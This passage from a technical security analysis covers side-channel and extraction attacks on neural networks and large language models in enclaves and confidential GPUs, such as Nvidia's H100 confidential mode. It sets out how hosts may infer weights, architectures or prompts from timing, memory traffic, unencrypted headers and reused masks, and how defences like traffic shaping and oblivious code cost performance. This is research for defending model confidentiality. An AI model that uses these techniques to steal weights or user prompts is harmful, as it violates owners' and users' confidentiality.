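Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) point out in *ObfuNAS* that an attacker who wants a good design can train the disguised architecture instead of finding the real one. In one of their examples, the original network classified 77.2 percent of small photographs correctly, while a disguised architecture chosen only to look different reached 93.0 percent when the researchers trained it from scratch.

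Zhou and colleagues therefore assume a worst-case attacker, who can read the running architecture perfectly and train a network as well as the owner can, and who lacks only the weights. Their tool searches for disguises that are hard to train. One of its methods adds a shortcut between two layers and multiplies its output by zero. This leaves the victim network's answers unchanged, but an attacker who copies the shortcut without the zero gets a network that learns less well.

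In the best case, the thief's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 87.0 percent, while the victim did 14 percent more arithmetic. The method barely worked on AlphaNet, a family of more refined networks for larger photographs, where the thief's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the victim's and was sometimes slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's shortcuts already make large networks easy to train.

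Transformers have similar shortcuts, since each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The eight dummy layers in the earlier calculation would probably have the same weakness. A thief who believed that Llama-3-8B had 40 layers would spend about a quarter more on training for the same amount of text and might well get a better model. A misleading number of layers may therefore give very little protection to an owner whose main concern is that a rival will copy the design.

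### Shaping traffic in a secure accelerator

Some designs for secure accelerators hide timing in the hardware. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2024) builds on SESAME, an earlier design by the same group that sends memory requests at a constant rate. The accelerator puts its requests in a queue, and a small circuit sends one at each fixed interval. The circuit sends a fake request if the queue is empty, and the accelerator waits if the queue is full. An attacker on the memory bus therefore sees the same steady traffic whatever the layer.

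The rate has to stay the same for the whole model, but layers need different amounts of data. A high rate wastes energy on fake requests, while a low one delays the layers that need the most data. Obsidian, a planning tool, reduces this waste by looking for the best rate and the best way to divide each layer into tiles. It also fetches data for later layers in some of the slots that would otherwise carry fake requests.

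In simulations of seven networks, including a basic transformer, Obsidian's plans ran faster than an unoptimised version of the same secure design, by 29.6 percent on a cloud accelerator and 20.6 percent on a smaller device. These figures therefore do not measure the full overhead of the protection. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that the overhead of such defences has kept them out of real-time use.

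A large language model would be an awkward case because it uses memory differently when processing a prompt and when generating text. When Llama-3-8B generates text on the Jetson, it reads weights at the full 102 GB per second. While it processes a prompt of 2,048 tokens, a feed-forward matrix needs only about 18 GB per second of weights, plus the inputs and results. A rate set for generation would therefore fill much of the prompt phase with fake requests. The designers could choose a separate rate for each phase, since the host can usually tell the phases apart anyway.

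Shaping hides changes in the traffic rate, but a host that knows the rate can still multiply it by the model's running time to estimate the total traffic. The equivalent for TZ-LLM would be to start NPU jobs of equal length at fixed times, using dummy jobs whenever the CPU is not ready. This would close the gaps between groups of tiles but keep the NPU busy while other apps were waiting for it.

### Dummies against branches and skipped work

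Dummies can hide how much work an enclave does, but they are poorly suited to hiding decisions within that work. In the attack by Spielman and colleagues, the host counts instructions to learn which case of the exponential function runs for each neuron. If the enclave added calls to the function with random inputs, the attacker could change one input to the network, repeat the run, and identify the real calls because only they would respond consistently.

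Data-oblivious code executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the values. It would calculate all 11 cases of the exponential function and select the right result with an instruction that does not branch. If this took 200 operations each time, the activation functions of Llama-3-8B would need about 92 million operations per token, or about 1 percent of the 7.5 billion multiplications in its matrices.

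Dense matrix multiplication may already be data-oblivious. Hong and colleagues varied the inputs and weights of networks in TensorFlow and recorded which lines of code ran. The multiplication code ran the same way every time, so they could not recover any weights. They did not measure how fast the hardware ran it. Data-oblivious code can still leak if the chip takes longer to multiply very small numbers, as in the attack by Gongye and colleagues. The developer also has to check the compiled program for branches the compiler added.

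Looking up a token's row in the vocabulary matrix requires a different fix, because the address depends on the token. The program can read the whole matrix every time and keep only the row it needs. For Llama-3-8B, that means reading 558 MB to get 4,352 bytes. On the Jetson, this would take 5.5 milliseconds per generated token, about 7 percent of the total time. Oblivious RAM, a more general method, continually moves and re-encrypts data so that the addresses reveal nothing about which item the program needed. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a slowdown of about ten times.

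Dummy loading adds the most overhead when a model runs fast because it skips work. SparSEEty recovered users' prompts by tracking which neurons a program read. To hide the choice completely, the program would have to read every neuron for every token, as an ordinary dense model does. Based on how often neurons were active in that study's ReLU-type models, the program would read between 4 and 67 times as many neurons' weights from the affected matrices. Reading a few extra neurons at random would add less overhead, but the attacker could then look for the most likely token instead of an exact match.

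The same applies to a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to two of eight experts. Running all eight would hide the choice but take four times as much feed-forward work. In TZ-LLM, where the host sees jobs rather than pages, dummy jobs could hide part of the choice with less computation. During a short prompt, the enclave could run a dummy job for each expert that had received no tokens, which would keep the number of jobs constant. Long prompts would be harder to handle, because the enclave would also have to pad the jobs of experts that had received fewer tokens.

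### How close the tests come to a protected language model

None of these experiments tested a defence on a full-size language model in a working enclave. Obsidian comes closest, because it plans work for an accelerator that is itself an enclave, but it ran only in simulation and its transformer was basic. Hong and colleagues, Li and colleagues and both groups that followed them worked with image networks. Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers to future work in NeuroUnlock.

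A realistic test on TZ-LLM would have to give the attacker everything the host can record, because a defence that hides the matrix sizes in one signal does not help much if another signal reveals them. Job times could reveal the sizes even with fixed memory blocks, and the gaps between jobs could reveal them even with equal tiles. The attacker should also be able to run many prompts of different lengths and should know how the defence works, since NeurObfuscator looked strong until it was tested against an attacker who had a copy of the tool.

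## What deployed systems and the public record show

A company that puts a real model in an enclave relies on the hardware manufacturer's promises, and Intel and AMD promise only partial protection against side channels. Spielman and colleagues point out that developers using SGX should therefore not use a secret number to choose a position in a table or to decide whether to call a routine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026), AMD's design assumes a hypervisor that can change page tables, inject interrupts, and pause or copy the virtual machine at will. SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor with these powers but aims to make most attacks that use them fail.

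Nvidia says that the H100 closes one side channel in hardware by disabling all its performance counters in confidential mode. Leaky DNN and NeuroUnlock, two of the laboratory attacks on GPUs, relied on such counters. *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (2023), an ACM Queue article by Nvidia engineers, adds that developers can debug performance in a separate mode, and that the attestation report shows when a GPU is in it. A customer can therefore check that the GPU is not in that mode before sending it a model.

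### Should a threat model leave side channels out?

The main argument for leaving out protection against timing and memory-access leaks is that a chip cannot distinguish a program's secret data from the rest. To be safe, it would have to hide every operation's timing and memory accesses, which would slow down every customer's software. Isolation is still useful without this protection because it stops an administrator from copying the weights directly out of memory. For a research system such as TZ-LLM, omitting this protection lets the designers concentrate on loading a large model quickly.

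The counterargument is that the developers left to prevent these leaks are poorly placed to do so. They usually take their mathematical functions from libraries written for speed. Spielman and colleagues note that programmers have hardened cryptographic libraries against side channels but have paid much less attention to machine-learning libraries.

Confidential GPUs make this worse, because part of their appeal is that customers don't have to change their software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of Nvidia's system, describes it as requiring no modifications to existing applications. But a customer who runs an unmodified application has not done the work that processor manufacturers leave to developers. A research paper can reasonably exclude side channels if it states the exclusion, but this is harder to defend in a product that companies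 buy to keep weights from the machine's owner.

How much the exclusion matters also depends on who controls the host. Nvidia's documentation describes one arrangement for AI laboratories with dedicated machines, in which the laboratory runs the host software itself and trusts its own administrators. The only party it does not trust is the owner of the building and hardware. The host software can still record page faults, but the laboratory running it also owns the model. In another arrangement, the customer controls only a confidential virtual machine, and the host is a possible attacker.

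### What Nvidia's confidential mode hides

A confidential GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. When the system starts, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

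This encryption stops a serious form of theft. Gu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed neural networks by tapping the connection between CPU and GPU. One of these, the 2021 Hermes attack, produced copies that lost no accuracy, according to its paper. In confidential mode, the same tap would capture encrypted data.

The GPU has to work with decrypted weights. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, but the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who try this.

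A firewall keeps the host's software out of the protected memory and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million positions in the range where the host normally finds those registers. About 8 percent returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 positions did with it on. They call on Nvidia to explain what these remaining registers do and why the host needs them.

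The host can watch the staging buffers and the traffic to the GPU. It doesn't get the lists of tensor sizes and job durations that TZ-LLM gives its host, because the driver runs inside the virtual machine.

### Leaks that researchers have measured

Gu and colleagues identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They modified the open parts of Nvidia's software to record what happened on each route and examined the memory that the host can read.

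| Route | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GPU | Contents encrypted, headers readable | Measured leak |
| The driver's own memory transfers | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take longer than those of up to 256 bytes | Measured difference, no attack shown |
| Reports of memory faults | Host can see when a new report arrives | Measured leak, low risk |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Set-up queue readable, later commands encrypted | Measured leak |
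| Erasing freed GPU memory | Commands signed but not encrypted | Measured leak |
| CUDA, which carries weights and starts GPU operations | Nvidia's software is closed | Unknown |

The management commands handle tasks such as starting the GPU and allocating its resources. Each has an unencrypted header that gives its sequence number and number of parts. Gu and colleagues say an attacker can infer a command's type with high accuracy when it has more than one part. The host can therefore follow some of what the driver is doing, but it can't see the details inside each command, such as an amount of memory. It can also change the queue's pointers so that commands repeat, run in a different order or don't run. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers too.

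For the timing test, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was spent handling the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Timing could therefore reveal roughly how large a transfer was, but they did not use it to learn anything about a program. The test also covered only the driver's own small transfers, while weights go through CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs, so it does not show that a host can measure the size of a weight matrix.

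The commands for erasing memory most resemble TZ-LLM's memory requests. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends the GPU commands to overwrite it, dividing large areas into smaller pieces. The host can read these commands but can't forge them, because the GPU checks the signature on each one. Each command has to specify which memory to overwrite, so the host could probably work out how much the program freed. Gu and colleagues did not attempt this. It would reveal little about a server that keeps one model loaded for weeks, and more about one that often swaps models.

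### Leaks that remain suspected

The route that matters most for a neural network is also the least understood. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver fetch two groups of encryption keys, which is consistent with a design that encrypts weights, programs and launch settings. They could not trace how the driver used the keys, and they present their account of this route as speculation.

Performance studies show where confidential mode takes extra time, which hints at where the host might look for information. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4 to 8 percent and attributes the loss to data transfers and to starting GPU operations. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead. These studies measured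 speed, and a slow transfer does not by itself leak information.

However, the transfers pass through memory that the host can read, and encryption normally hides a message's contents but not its length. The host could probably estimate a model's total size by adding up the amount of encrypted data transferred while the server loads the model. If the software copied each matrix separately, the breaks between copies might also reveal the size of each matrix.

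Once the weights are on the GPU, they stay there, and the traffic for each token is mostly commands. If the driver sent a separate message for every operation, the host could count the operations and perhaps the layers. Software that records the whole sequence and replays it, as Chen did to speed up generation, might need only one message per token, in which case the host could not infer the number of layers from the launch pattern.

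Models too large for one GPU may be more exposed. *Confidential LLM Inference* explains that the H100's direct links to other GPUs are unprotected, so confidential traffic between GPUs has to go through the host machine. When a program splits each matrix across several GPUs, the GPUs typically have to combine their results twice per layer. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that would mean 64 exchanges per token, each involving vectors of 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number. A host that could tell these exchanges apart would learn the number of layers and the width. These figures are calculated, and the encrypted messages might be padded or combined. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their direct links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so these exchanges would no longer need to pass through the host's memory.

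The CPU side has better-documented weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite attacks published in 2024 and 2025 that single-step Intel TDX, and others that use the CPU's performance counters against both AMD SEV-SNP and TDX. In a GPU server, the CPU handles the user's text mainly through the tokeniser, which turns the text into tokens. *OTRO* explains that the tokeniser's table lookups can reveal the exact prompt even if the link to the GPU is encrypted and the GPU's memory is trusted. For such a server, the evidence of a threat is therefore stronger for users' text than for the weights.

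### Operators and independent checks

Companies already offer confidential inference, or plan to. Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, and a 2025 Anthropic publication, cited by Jo and colleagues, describes confidential inference in trusted virtual machines. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's technology will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features on servers for Apple's customers. It also describes a system from Deepgram and Fortanix that keeps the weights of voice models encrypted while they run on a customer's premises.

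Apple's users want to keep their requests private, while Deepgram has to protect its weights from a customer who controls the building and perhaps the host. Deepgram's situation resembles that of a language model on a phone. A promise to keep weights encrypted covers their contents, but the customer may still be able to learn the sizes of the matrices or the duration of each operation.

Outsiders have examined parts of these systems. Google's security teams published reviews of AMD's secure processor in 2022 and Intel TDX in 2023. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, list both reviews among the work that has uncovered flaws in confidential virtual machines. They also studied the GPU independently and reported their findings to Nvidia, but they had to rely partly on patents and a developer forum because Nvidia does not publish full specifications and much of the software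 is closed.

An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurements, which a customer can compare with Nvidia's reference values to confirm that the GPU runs approved firmware. Approved firmware that leaks sizes or timings will still pass this check.

### The gap in research on transformers

*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents by researchers at Imperial College London, treats side channels as an open problem. It compares seven systems that protect language models or agents, of which three partially address side channels and four don't address them at all.

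The survey found no systematic study of side channels specific to transformers in enclaves, including those in attention, the key-value cache and speculative decoding. It leaves out older enclave research with no direct bearing on language models or agents, so attacks on image networks in SGX don't contradict this finding. Those attacks show what a host can do to a neural network, but a transformer performs different computations and has different data to leak.

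Among later studies, SparSEEty exploits skipped neurons and *OTRO* deals with the tokeniser, but neither covers attention, the key-value cache or speculative decoding. Jo and colleagues also cite attacks on key-value caches shared by several users and on the hardware caches of locally run models. Attackers in those settings have different access than an enclave's host does, so the results would need new tests before anyone applied them to a system like TZ-LLM.

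### What a lack of reported thefts can show

Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public report of a side-channel attack that stole an on-device language model's weights. The lack of reports is more reassuring if such a theft would be likely to become public. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one has happened should, given the lack of reports, lower that estimate to about 19 percent if only one theft in 20 becomes public, but to about 2 percent if nine in ten do.

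The figure is probably low. The attacker controls the host and its logs, which the model's owner cannot inspect. Some attacks also barely affect performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that TDX itself reduced the throughput of Llama-2-7B by 5.5 to 10.7 percent and that response times varied noticeably. SparSEEty with up to 100 neurons causes a similar slowdown, so an owner who had never measured the same machine without an attack running could easily mistake it for normal overhead. Single-stepping slows a program far more, so an owner would be more likely to notice it.

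A thief can also use a stolen model privately. If the attack produced a surrogate instead of the exact weights, the owner might not be able to prove the theft even after finding the copy.

Enclaves have also offered few targets. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18 percent said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent said they were testing it. The survey covered all kinds of computing and was commissioned by the Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology. Few thieves would choose a difficult side-channel attack while many other models are unprotected or openly published.

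Some protected designs have also had weaknesses that are much easier to exploit than a side channel. To save time, an enclave can disguise numbers with secret values and pass most of the matrix work to an unprotected GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes a 2026 attack on designs that prepare these secret values in advance and reuse them. Reuse lets an observer compare the disguised numbers. If a program adds the same secret number to 5 and to 8, an observer cannot recover either original from the results, but can subtract one result from the other and learn that the originals differ by 3.

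The attack recovered the weights of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes, compared with the 400 years calculated earlier for a threshold search, and it also worked at the scale of 405 billion weights. The demonstration used a model that anyone can download, so it exposed no secret weights. The attack would not work on TZ-LLM, where the NPU processes the real weights in secure memory and the enclave never sends disguised weights to the host. But it shows that a large language model's weights can leak from a design that uses an enclave, even if memory sizes and job times reveal nothing about them.
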